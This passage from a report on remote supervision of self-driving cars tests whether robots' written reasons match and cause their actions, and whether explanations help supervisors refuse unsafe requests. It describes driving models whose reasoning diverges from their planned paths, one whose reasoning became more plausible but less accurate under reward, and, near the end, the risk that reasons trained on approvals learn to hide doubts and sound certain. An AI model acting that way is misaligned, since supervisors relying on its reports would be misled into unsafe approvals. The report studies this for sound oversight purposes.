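The gap is 60 percentage points. With 200 requests, its sampling error is at most about ten points either way, so chance does not explain it. The stated causes clearly had an influence that random regions lacked. Without the control, the developers might have attributed all 150 cancelled requests to the stated cause. The control shows that at least 120 requests were cancelled when the stated cause was removed but not when a random region was edited.

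Some of the 50 requests that the robot still made after the stated cause was removed may have had accurate explanations. As with the bus's lights and stop arm, a scene may contain two causes that are each sufficient, such as a van and a row of cones that both block the lane. In other cases, the edit may have left traces of the van. Developers have to check each of the 50 requests, and can try removing both possible causes together.

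A request that disappears when the developers remove the van from the scene doesn't prove the explanation right either. The request would disappear whether the car needed permission to cross the line or had failed to classify the van. The test confirms that the van mattered, but the supervisor needs to know why. To find out, the developers can leave the van in place and change the solid line to a dashed one. If the request disappears, the rule against crossing a solid line caused it. Otherwise, something else did.

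The 75% is also an average. Suppose windblown plastic caused ten of the 200 requests and the car's explanation wrongly identified nearby cones as the cause every time. The overall figure could still be 75%, so developers should report the result for each type of request, especially the rare and dangerous ones.

### When the edited picture looks wrong to the software

Removing a van from the picture leaves a hole, and the program that fills it may leave a smear or the van's shadow behind. The software may then ask for help because the edited picture looks unfamiliar, so an accurate explanation would fail the test.

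Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took unusual care when removing objects from driving pictures. They compared three removal programs on a sample of pictures and had five people rate the results out of 5. The best program, which also removes shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline, averaged 4.61, while the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then discarded edits that still showed signs of the object, such as a red glow from the tail lights of a removed car.

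Even if an edited picture convinces five people, the robot's software may still treat it as unusual. Developers can check this by running the robot's own test for unfamiliar scenes on the edited pictures. If the test rates them as more unfamiliar than the originals, the developers cannot tell the effect of the missing object from the effect of the editing. Robots with several types of sensor add a further difficulty, because removing a van from the video but not from the lidar data creates a conflict that never occurs on a real street.

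Developers can avoid editing pictures by deleting the van from the list of detected objects and rerunning only the planner. This is fast and leaves no smears, but it would miss a cause earlier in the system, such as the dirty lens. The cleanest test is to park a real van on a test track, record the request, drive the van away and repeat the run. Few companies could do that hundreds of times, but a handful of staged cases would show whether the edited pictures can be trusted.

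### Randomising the model behind a highlight

Highlighted image regions need an extra test because a highlight can look sensible without depending on what the software has learned. Some highlighting methods behave much like an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects in any picture. A supervisor who sees a bus outlined may take this as evidence that the software recognised the bus.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced a way to catch this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A trained model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced these with random numbers, either in stages through the whole network or one layer at a time, and produced the highlight again. A highlight that explains the trained model should change when what the model learned is removed.

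A model with only two inputs shows why. Let its output be

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A method that measures sensitivity gives w₁ and w₂ as the importance of the two inputs. If training produced the values 2 and 0, the first input has all the importance. Replacing these values with random ones, such as 0.3 and −1.1, moves most of the importance to the second input. An edge detector applied to the inputs would produce the same output both times.

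One way to check an explanation method is to randomise the model's parameters and see whether the highlighted regions change. Researchers measure the change with statistics such as rank correlation, which compares the order of the regions from most to least important. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to the parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found that the highlights changed a great deal, as they should. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to software that locates objects in a picture, which is closer to what a robot runs.

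*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task, which is a serious weakness. When the researchers built tasks in which the relevant object was known, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain version of the method passed. If every training picture has one object in the middle, a good highlight and a random one may both land there, so a failure may come from the pictures rather than the method. The paper notes that for real scenes, nobody has a correct highlight to compare with.

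Even a clear pass shows only that the highlights depend on the trained software in general. The removal test is needed to check whether the bright patch over a stop arm influenced the decision in an individual request. It covers the arm, and then an equal area elsewhere.

### Comparing the proposal with the driven path

Checking whether the robot kept to its proposal is the easiest of the three tests, since the proposed and actual paths are both sets of positions and times. The car proposed to cross the line by up to 1.1 metres and return after about 6 seconds. If the record shows 1.6 metres and 9 seconds, and the tolerance is 0.2 metres and 2 seconds, the car exceeded both limits and did not carry out the manoeuvre the supervisor approved.

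Some departures are right, such as when a car waits three seconds longer for a cyclist. If a check counted this as a fault, developers would learn to value obedience over safety. The log should therefore record the cause of each departure, and reviewers should treat an extra delay differently from an extra half metre in the oncoming lane.

Written plans are harder to compare because the text must first be translated into movements. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA used rules to do this for its driving model. Software turns the planned path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares the two. The text passes only if it fits both the speed changes and the steering, and it fails automatically if the rules can't interpret it.

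What a robot says its hand will do can be checked against how the hand then moves. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) looked for statements that a robot was about to grasp or release something, then measured whether the gap between its fingers narrowed or widened in the movement that followed. A similar check could be used on a warehouse arm that asks to lift the upper of two parcels, though the system would also have to establish which parcel the fingers closed on.

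### Models that answer without the picture

These tests matter most when a language model writes the reason, because it can give a sensible account of a scene without using the picture of it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They gave 12 models clear pictures, pictures degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black pictures.

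One group of questions was about what a particular vehicle or pedestrian was doing. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Correct with the picture | Correct with a black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0% | 23.5% |
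| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People who saw the clear pictures scored 93.3%. GPT-4o did as well without the picture as with it. On open questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, its answers scored about 95% as high when it was given a black picture instead. The questions gave clues by stating which camera had seen the object and where it was in the frame, and a model can often guess from this that a car is going straight ahead.

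Equal scores do not quite prove that GPT-4o ignored the pictures, because it may have got different questions right each time. Comparing the answers one by one would show whether this happened. The models tested also predate the driving models of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test is still worth running on any model that writes request text. If a model is given a black picture and still describes a white van with its doors closed, its text should not reach a supervisor.

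The models also rarely mentioned that a picture was damaged unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the damage in the question, some models began to answer that they couldn't tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures with a failed camera fell by about 13 points. Answering "I can't tell" lowers a test score, but a robot that asks for help should report that it can't see. The on-board system usually detects a camera failure, so it should pass this information to the model that writes the text.

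*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a later benchmark, USB, that uses 20 kinds of disturbance on less orderly roads and scores the quality of the reasoning as well as the decision. NVIDIA's results show that such quality scores should be treated with care.

### Better reasoning with a worse match

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and text and produces movement. It writes a short account of what it will do and why, then plans the next six seconds of driving. NVIDIA first trained it to imitate examples, then rewarded it for different qualities. Another model graded the written reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference text, and the rules described above measured how often the reasoning matched the planned path.

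| Training | Reasoning grade | Reasoning matched the path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% |
| With a reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 53% |
| With a further reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% |

Rewarding good reasoning raised the grade by almost half but made the text a worse predictor of what the car would do. This is the clearest available evidence that an explanation can become more plausible while becoming less accurate. A company could make the same mistake if it tries to improve its request messages based on how convincing people find them.

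The rise to 85% is encouraging, but NVIDIA used the same rules to reward the model and to score it, so the model may have learned to satisfy those rules without improving on a different measure. The result also comes from the smallest version of the model, which has half a billion parameters.

A match between the reasoning text and the decision also doesn't show that the reasoning caused the decision. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's path planner uses the stored results of everything the model has processed, both images and reasoning. The decision could therefore depend on the images alone, even if the text happens to agree with it.

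When NVIDIA prepared the reference texts, people explaining a recorded manoeuvre could cite only what had been visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that they would not present later events as causes. Exception requests would benefit from a similar rule, because a language model that writes the reason three seconds after the trigger could mention a pedestrian who arrived in between. Software can prevent this by rejecting any fact time-stamped after the trigger.

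### Changing the reasoning to see whether the car reacts

Manalu and colleagues tested the causal link directly on four driving models. They kept the pictures the same, edited each model's reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved. In one edit, another language model rewrote the decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". In another, they deleted the text.

The researchers included two controls. They used a paraphrase to measure how much the path moves when only the wording changes, and subtracted that movement from the results. They also blanked the cameras, which gave them a large change for comparison. The table shows the average movement in metres.

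| Model | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | under 0.01 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Text stating the opposite decision affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did. Changing the meaning did affect the two Alpamayo models, but even for Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras.

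That comparison is a little harsh, because a car without pictures may plan almost any path, while moving over for a parked truck shifts the path by only a metre or so. But some of the rewritten decisions changed stopping to driving on, which should shift the path by many metres over a few seconds, so an average of 0.64 is still low.

Without changing the text, the researchers then checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" planned a path that ended on that side.

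| Model and data set | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but this result isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's 85% because the two figures measure different things. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this study had only the imitation training, for which NVIDIA reported 62%. Alpamayo-1.5 did have further training with rewards, so a lack of it can't explain that model's result. The study's measure may also misjudge small manoeuvres. A car that moves left around a truck and returns to its lane ends up roughly in the middle, and on a bend the side the path ends on depends on the road. NVIDIA's rules instead assess movements along the way.

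AutoVLA's text and path agreed about nine times in ten, but changing the text's meaning hardly changed the path. Both probably depend on something else, such as the pictures or driving instruction the model receives. A supervisor could therefore use the text to predict where the car will go, but could not rely on it to learn why.

In some systems, the design alone shows that the written reasoning can't affect the decision. The researchers excluded a model called OmniDrive because its path planner doesn't receive that reasoning. Before running any test, a buyer should ask whether the part of the system that makes the decision receives the written reasoning.

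### Whether the reasoning follows the picture

In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues also edited the picture to remove the object identified as important in a model's reasoning. When the models ran again, none of the new reasoning treated the missing object as present. This result is good, and better than DriveBench's results with black pictures would suggest, although the two studies used different models and questions.

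The planned path did not always change when the explanation did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was edited out, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The study gives examples of this mismatch but no overall rate. It also compares removing an object with blanking the cameras, not with removing an irrelevant object, so unlike the 200-request example, it cannot separate the object's influence from the effect of the editing itself.

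Research on robot arms suggests something similar. *When Reasoning Helps Action* tested the effect of correcting errors in what a model called DeepThinkVLA wrote about its grip and its next action. The arm's movements changed when the text changed, but the corrections had no clear relationship with what the arm did afterwards. The arm failed in 21.1% of attempts without corrections, so it had plenty of room to improve.

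The models in these experiments wrote about ordinary driving or handling tasks, and none of the robots was asking for permission. Until a model has passed a removal test on real requests, its text should stay labelled as a description.

### Which checks can run when

| When | Check | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Every fact in the reason is in the trace and older than the trigger | Misses errors in the trace itself |
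| Live | A second sensor agrees on the object and the gap | Both sensors may fail in heavy rain |
| Live | The planned path fits the text and the approved limits | Needs rules for interpreting the text |
| Before release | Perception output against labelled recordings | Covers only situations that someone has recorded |
| Before release | Removal of the stated cause, with a control | Edited pictures may look unnatural |
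| Before release | Randomised model, black pictures, edited reasoning | Tests the method in general, not one request |
| Afterwards | Labels based on what the robot saw later | Mostly limited to approved requests |
| Afterwards | Driven path against the proposal | The manoeuvre is already over |
| Afterwards | Full replay of an incident | Depends on what the company kept |

Live checks have to finish before the request goes out or the robot moves. Comparing text with a planned path is quick enough, since Alpamayo-R1 writes its reasoning and plans a path in about 99 milliseconds, and matching the two by rule should add little. *Do What You Say* proposes verifying at run time that a robot's actions agree with its written plan. For permission requests, the best time to check is before the car moves. Once it is in the oncoming lane, stopping because it has strayed half a metre from the proposal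 may be more dangerous than finishing the manoeuvre.

Removing an object from video is too slow to do while a supervisor waits. Deleting it from the object list and rerunning the planner may be fast enough, and a robot could do this before sending each request. If the planner still produces the request without the object stated as its cause, the robot could add "cause uncertain" to the message.

The pre-release tests need repeating for every new version of the software, because a planner update can change what triggers a request while the message templates stay the same. The edited requests should include recent ones, or the test will gradually stop matching the requests supervisors see.

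### What a replay needs

To rerun a request, developers need everything that went into it:

- the raw sensor data, starting well before the trigger
- the perception output and the trace, with time stamps
- the versions of the software, the model and the map
- the settings and any random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices
- the state of monitors that count time or distance
- the message, the answer and the path the robot then drove

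If one of these is missing, the software may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the edit. For example, if a car had already waited 11 seconds when the recording begins, its 12-second monitor will not trigger on time. Manalu and colleagues guarded against this by feeding each model's unedited reasoning back through the same procedure and repeating the runs with three random seeds.

The record needs to include exactly what the supervisor saw, because a replay of the robot does not reproduce it. The car's camera may record a sharp picture while the supervisor sees a small, compressed one that freezes for two seconds. This means recording the pictures as they appeared on the screen, with their delay, the camera the supervisor had selected, any zoom or rewinding, the outlines and warnings displayed, and the time of each click. The public account of the school bus in Austin does not include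 what the supervisor saw.

A screen recording captures most of this and takes little storage. At an assumed 4 megabits per second, a one-minute recording takes 30 megabytes, so 1,000 requests a day at one minute each would need about 30 gigabytes. The recording cannot show where the supervisor was looking, and it cannot be used to rerun the on-board system. A company therefore needs both kinds of record, with a shared clock or time stamp to line them up.

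### What the companies say they keep

The letters that Interiano and representatives of the six other companies sent to the senator include short statements about logging.

| Company | What it says it records | The supervisor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session, from the moment the supervisor opens the tool, linked to a user identity | Probably part of the session recording, but the letter does not specify |
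| May Mobility | Every proposal by a supervisor, in the vehicle's log | Screen recordings of shifts |
| Motional | Remote interactions, kept under its retention policy | Not mentioned |
| Nuro | Detailed logs, so that it can analyse every interaction | Not mentioned |
| Tesla | All remote actions throughout a session | Not mentioned |
| Waymo | Every interaction between a supervisor and a vehicle | Not mentioned |
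| Zoox | All inputs by supervisors | Not mentioned |

May Mobility's letter gives the most useful detail. The company does not keep the raw data streamed to the supervisor after the session ends. Its screen recordings, made for training and operational improvement, may preserve what the supervisor saw. The letter gives no retention period for them, but says the company permanently deletes all logs and data when their set periods end. It doesn't say whether the vehicle keeps its own copy of the sensor data. Without such a copy, an investigator could watch the screen recording but could not rerun the software with the stated cause removed.

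The other letters mostly describe recording the person's side of the exchange. Records of "all inputs" or "all remote actions" would show an investigator that a supervisor pressed "No" at 7:56, much as records kept under the German rule would. None of the seven letters mentions keeping the reason the vehicle gave or the version of the software that produced it. The companies may well keep both without having mentioned it, since the senator asked how they log and review remote assistance but did not ask about explanations.

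Some companies appear able to replay a request. Waymo trains its supervisors with recordings of real events, and its response team gathers sensor logs, among other materials, after a crash. May Mobility simulates real events that a supervisor could have handled better. Motional trains its software on plans that people have reviewed, together with data from the vehicle. These uses need some record of the scene, but a company that saves only crashes and mistakes would have a poor sample for estimating how often its explanations are right. A random sample of ordinary requests, stored in full, would be more useful.

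### What IEEE 7001-2021 asks

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots and vehicles. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels describe features that an assessor can check. The standard does not prescribe one level for every product, so a manufacturer or customer has to decide which is appropriate.

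A remote supervisor would count as a user. At level 3, a user can ask the system for a brief explanation of what it has just done, and at level 4, for an explanation of what it would do in a given situation. For an exception request, these correspond roughly to "Why did you stop?" and "What will you do if I refuse?" For investigators, the levels mainly concern what the system records and how usable the records are.

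The standard treats transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, so a fluent explanation that gives the wrong cause would go against its purpose. However, the standard includes no removal test or maximum error rate. A company that claims a level for its users has shown that the explanation function exists, but a buyer would still need results like the 75% and 15% above, broken down by type of request, to know how often the explanations are right.

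## Testing whether supervisors make better decisions

A company may know that most of its robot's reasons name the real cause, but not whether its supervisors approve the right requests. Supervisors might misread an accurate reason, skip it, or approve a request simply because it includes a reason. To find out, testers have to give supervisors requests whose right answers the testers know, and count the mistakes.

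### Why trust, satisfaction and speed mislead

Many studies of robot explanations ask people how much they trust the robot. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had people work with a simulated scouting robot that had a faulty camera. Average trust in the robot's ability, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.3 without explanations and about 6.1 with them, although the camera was equally faulty in both cases. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the explaining robot more because it was more useful. That may be right, but a trust score alone cannot show whether an explanation was useful or merely sounded good.

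*When To Seek Help* (2024) estimated that a robot collecting objects under human supervision could also raise trust by asking for help in complex tasks. A car might therefore earn better ratings by asking more often, whether or not its requests deserved approval.

User satisfaction can be a misleading guide to whether a display improves decisions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, usability appeared to fall but operators performed better, so choosing a display by satisfaction would have meant removing useful information. Conversely, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested software that advised people on whether beer reviews were positive. Of the participants who saw explanations written by an expert, 70% rated the advice useful, against 57% of those who saw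 only a confidence score, but the group given explanations was not significantly more accurate.

Self-rated understanding has the same weakness. Some of the scouting robot's partners saw only a confidence percentage, which doesn't show how the robot reached its conclusion, but they still reported that they understood its decision-making.

Speed matters because the car may be blocking a lane and its pictures are going out of date. But, as in the puddle scenario, the fastest supervisor may be one who approves without looking. German law does not allow the supervisor's intervention to be time-critical, but Schrank and colleagues still timed how quickly people accepted and cleared requests, partly because a remote operations centre has to pay for itself. They also told participants to make the journey as smooth and quick as possible, while reminding them that they were responsible for the passengers'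 safety. Such instructions can change how readily people approve requests.

### Counting the two errors separately

In an invented example, a company tests two displays on the same 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unsafe. Display A gives short, plain reasons, and display B gives fluent ones.

| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| False approvals | 5 | 20 |
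| False refusals, out of 950 safe requests | 95 | 19 |
| Correct answers | 900 (90%) | 961 (96.1%) |

Supervisors give more correct answers with display B than with display A, but they also approve four times as many unsafe requests. Since 95% of the requests are safe, the percentage of correct answers mostly measures how supervisors handle the safe ones. A supervisor who approved all 1,000 requests without looking would be right 95% of the time, which is more often than supervisors are with display A.

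The company should therefore report each error as a share of the requests in which it could occur. The false-approval rate is 5 out of 50 (10%) for A and 20 out of 50 (40%) for B. The false-refusal rate is 95 out of 950 (10%) for A and 19 out of 950 (2%) for B.

These two rates also show whether supervisors can tell good requests from bad ones, or are just more willing to approve. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, assumes that each request gives the supervisor some impression of danger and that the supervisor refuses when the impression passes a cut-off. The ability to tell the two kinds of request apart is

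d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. This gives a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 for display A and 0.25 − (−2.05) = 2.30 for display B. With only 50 unsafe requests, the difference of 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

So B's supervisors are about as good at recognising danger as A's, but they need a stronger impression of it before they refuse. Stricter instructions could correct much of this reluctance. Under this model, if B's supervisors refused 90% of the unsafe requests, they would also refuse about 15% of the safe ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the company would need a display that raises d′.

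### How sure a supervisor should be before approving

Let p be the probability that the action is safe. Let B be the benefit of a good approval and H the harm of a bad one, both compared with refusing. Approving then has an expected gain of

p × B − (1 − p) × H

Refusing has a gain of zero, so the supervisor should approve only if this is positive, which means

p > H ÷ (H + B)

In the earlier lorry example, B was 10 and H was 50, so the threshold is 50 ÷ 60, or 83%. The car estimated only an 80% chance that the lorry was parked, so it was right to wait. If a bad approval does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold rises to 99%.

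Refusing can be dangerous too, and B in the formula includes this danger. If the car is stopped in a live lane and moving it is worth 50 units instead of 10, the threshold for the same manoeuvre falls to 50%.

The same two quantities determine which display is better. Compared with a perfect supervisor, display A loses 5H + 95B and display B loses 20H + 19B. A is better when 15H is greater than 76B, which means the harm of a bad approval is more than about five times the benefit of a good one. At the lorry's ratio of exactly five, the displays are almost equal, with losses of 120B for A and 119B for B. At a ratio of 50, the losses are 345B and 1,019B. The company should set the ratio before the test, or it will be tempted to pick one that favours the display it already likes.

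Nobody can judge in ten seconds whether a manoeuvre is 98% or 99% safe, so the company can turn the threshold into instructions for supervisors, such as to refuse the request whenever the area in front of the van is hidden and the car cannot creep forward to bring it into view.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measured people's decisions about a robot's advice when the robot was sometimes wrong. They recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 140. Each person carried out three missions in a simulated town, with eight buildings to search per mission. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start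 the search again.

Half of the robot versions were always right. The others had a camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some versions gave only the verdict, some added a confidence percentage, and some added what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), added a version that reported only the chemical sensor and camera readings. A POMDP is the planning method the robot used to weigh uncertain readings. These are the results for the faulty robot.

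| Average result | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Robot's advice followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The faulty robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than that, and people who received the confidence figure or three sensor readings did better. Those who did better must have followed the robot more selectively, because simply following it more often could not have taken them above 83%.

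The two-sensor version shows why some explanations are useless. A person who had learned that the camera missed gunmen, and was then told that it had seen none, still didn't know whether to put on the gear. The microphone provided independent evidence because it could pick up a suspicious conversation that the camera couldn't. The confidence figure helped in a similar way, because it fell when the sensors disagreed.

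Explanations made no statistically significant difference with the robot that was always right. People made correct decisions 93% of the time without an explanation and 88% of the time with a confidence figure.

These results have several weaknesses. The two papers report the same figures for the versions they share, so they count as one experiment. According to the companion paper, the team recruited people in two rounds. The verdict-only group came from the first round and the confidence and three-sensor groups from the second, so random assignment did not cover the most important comparison. In the companion paper, the team excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all of whom had worked with robots that gave explanations. If they left because they were struggling, the results overstate the benefit of explanations. Participants also found out whether the robot had been right after entering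 each building, which supervisors of real robots often don't.

### Choosing between proposed plans

Later studies used tasks closer to those of a supervisor who answers proposals. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant worked with three levels of agent transparency, so differences in skill between participants could not explain differences in results between levels.

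*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen and Barnes, 2016) describes user tests from an army project on this kind of work, with interfaces based on the three-level transparency model described earlier. As transparency increased, performance rose and participants' trust better matched the agent's quality. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the researchers meant that people accepted the agent's plan when it was correct and rejected it when it was incorrect. This is the right measure for exception requests. However, participants who rejected the first plan still had a second one to use, whereas a supervisor who refuses a car's only proposal may leave the car blocking the road.

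*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed such studies in safety-critical work and reached a cautiously positive conclusion. The review covered 17 articles, according to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. In a presentation, van de Merwe (2023) quoted the finding that transparency has a "promising effect" on performance without adding mental workload when people supervise a system or respond to its proposals. Supervisors do both when they handle exception requests.

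The same group then studied ships in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues), in which 34 professional navigators interpreted information from a system that plans how to avoid collisions and running aground. Using professionals makes the study more relevant than one with online volunteers. But interpreting a display comes before deciding whether to approve or refuse, and a supervisor can understand a scene and still approve too readily.

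In another maritime experiment, *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) gave people an imperfect but highly reliable aid for avoiding collisions. They sometimes added a confidence figure linked to the real difficulty of the case, hoping it would stop people from following the aid when they shouldn't. The figure did not fully solve this problem, possibly because people who rarely see an aid fail have little reason to study its confidence.

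### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues found a more serious problem in experiments with 1,626 people and no robots. Participants judged beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose tasks on which the software was about as accurate as people, whereas many earlier studies had used software that was far better than its users. In one of those studies, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the software 87% and people using the software 75%, so any explanation that made people obey the software more would have looked helpful.

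Everyone with an assistant saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the software highlighted influential words. For logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments supporting the assistant's answer, in the same style whether the answer was right or wrong.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the software's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A fluent but mistaken reason in an exception request could likewise lead a supervisor to a worse decision.

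On the book reviews, however, explanations improved results by 5% when the software was wrong. People working alone got most of those reviews right. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the software's mistakes and became more sceptical.

The team also tried showing an argument for the second-best answer whenever the software had low confidence. As intended, people then agreed with the software less often in those cases, but overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting an answer does not help much unless the person can work out the right one. A supervisor can often safely refuse when in doubt, so the same design might work better for permission requests than it did for reviews, though nobody has shown this with robots.

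### When a reason makes checking easier

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated assistant suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

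The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, the equivalent of the false-approval rate. The highlighted path made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a coloured line until it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size unaided.

The other studies supported the same account. People caught more errors when the explanation was easier to check. A list of moves such as "left, up, right" made checking harder because people had to trace each move on the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for correct answers.

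This is another reason to draw the planned path at the car's full width. A supervisor can't easily check "Lane has 1.4 m free, car needs 2.5 m" against a video, but can quickly see whether an outline crosses the line or touches the van.

The maze was a favourable case, though, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. If a car's software misses a cyclist, its reason for crossing the solid line can be accurate and easy to check while the manoeuvre is still unsafe. Supervisors might confirm the reason and stop looking for hazards.

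### Why the results differ

| Study | What people saw without an explanation | What revealed a wrong recommendation | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The verdict | Low confidence or conflicting sensors | Better decisions with the faulty robot |
| Bansal and colleagues | The answer and its confidence | Mostly the person's own judgement | No significant overall gain |
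| Vasconcelos and colleagues | The suggestion | A path through a wall | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted in large mazes |

The results differ partly because the studies compared explanations against different baselines. One of the two explanations that worked in Wang and colleagues' study was a confidence figure, which Bansal and colleagues gave to everyone who had an assistant. The two results are compatible if a confidence figure helps and further reasons add little to it.

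The explanations also differed in whether they contained evidence of the mistake. A suspicious conversation on the microphone and a path through a wall were both evidence, but a well-written argument for the wrong answer contained none and gave people another reason to agree. A robot's reason is therefore most likely to help if it changes visibly when the robot is wrong.

Newer robot experiments show how to get useful help from people, but they have not tested whether people refuse requests when they should. In the game that Ekpo and colleagues used, listeners never had a reason to refuse a request. In the 2025 roadworks study and the 2026 trial with the four-legged robot described earlier, people guided robots and had no unsafe proposal to turn down.

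### Showing the robot's own prediction

If the robot includes its own answer in the request, the supervisor may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. A supervisor who reads "Van is parked. Pass?" may look for signs that the van is parked and miss the brake lights.

One remedy is to show the supervisor the video and have them say whether the van is parked before the display reveals the robot's prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of such measures, including one that made people wait before they saw an explanation. These measures made people accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. In the terms used above, they may have moved the cut-off without raising d′. That can still be worthwhile if a bad approval is much more harmful than an unnecessary wait, but the delay makes such measures a poor choice for a car stopped in a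 dangerous place.

### Reasons trained on approvals

A company could train a language model to write better reasons by rewarding it when supervisors approve. Approvals are easy to collect, but this reward has the same flaw as choosing the wording that wins the most approvals. Even if nobody at the company intends it, the model may learn to leave out doubts, sound certain and mention the danger of waiting.

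None of the robot studies discussed here trained reasons on supervisors' approvals, so the available evidence is indirect. Bansal and colleagues found that, in text tasks, a persuasive reason can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, so such training could reward reasons that persuade supervisors to approve wrong requests. The closest evidence from driving is that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning matched its path less well after NVIDIA rewarded reasoning quality. That reward came from another model's grades, so the result does not show what happens when human approvals are the reward.

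A better reward follows from the approval threshold. The model gains B for each good approval, loses H for each bad one and gets nothing for a refusal. The two wordings compared in "Saying why the robot asked" show the difference. Of 100 requests, 80 deserve approval, and a bad approval is assumed to do five times as much harm as a good one does good.

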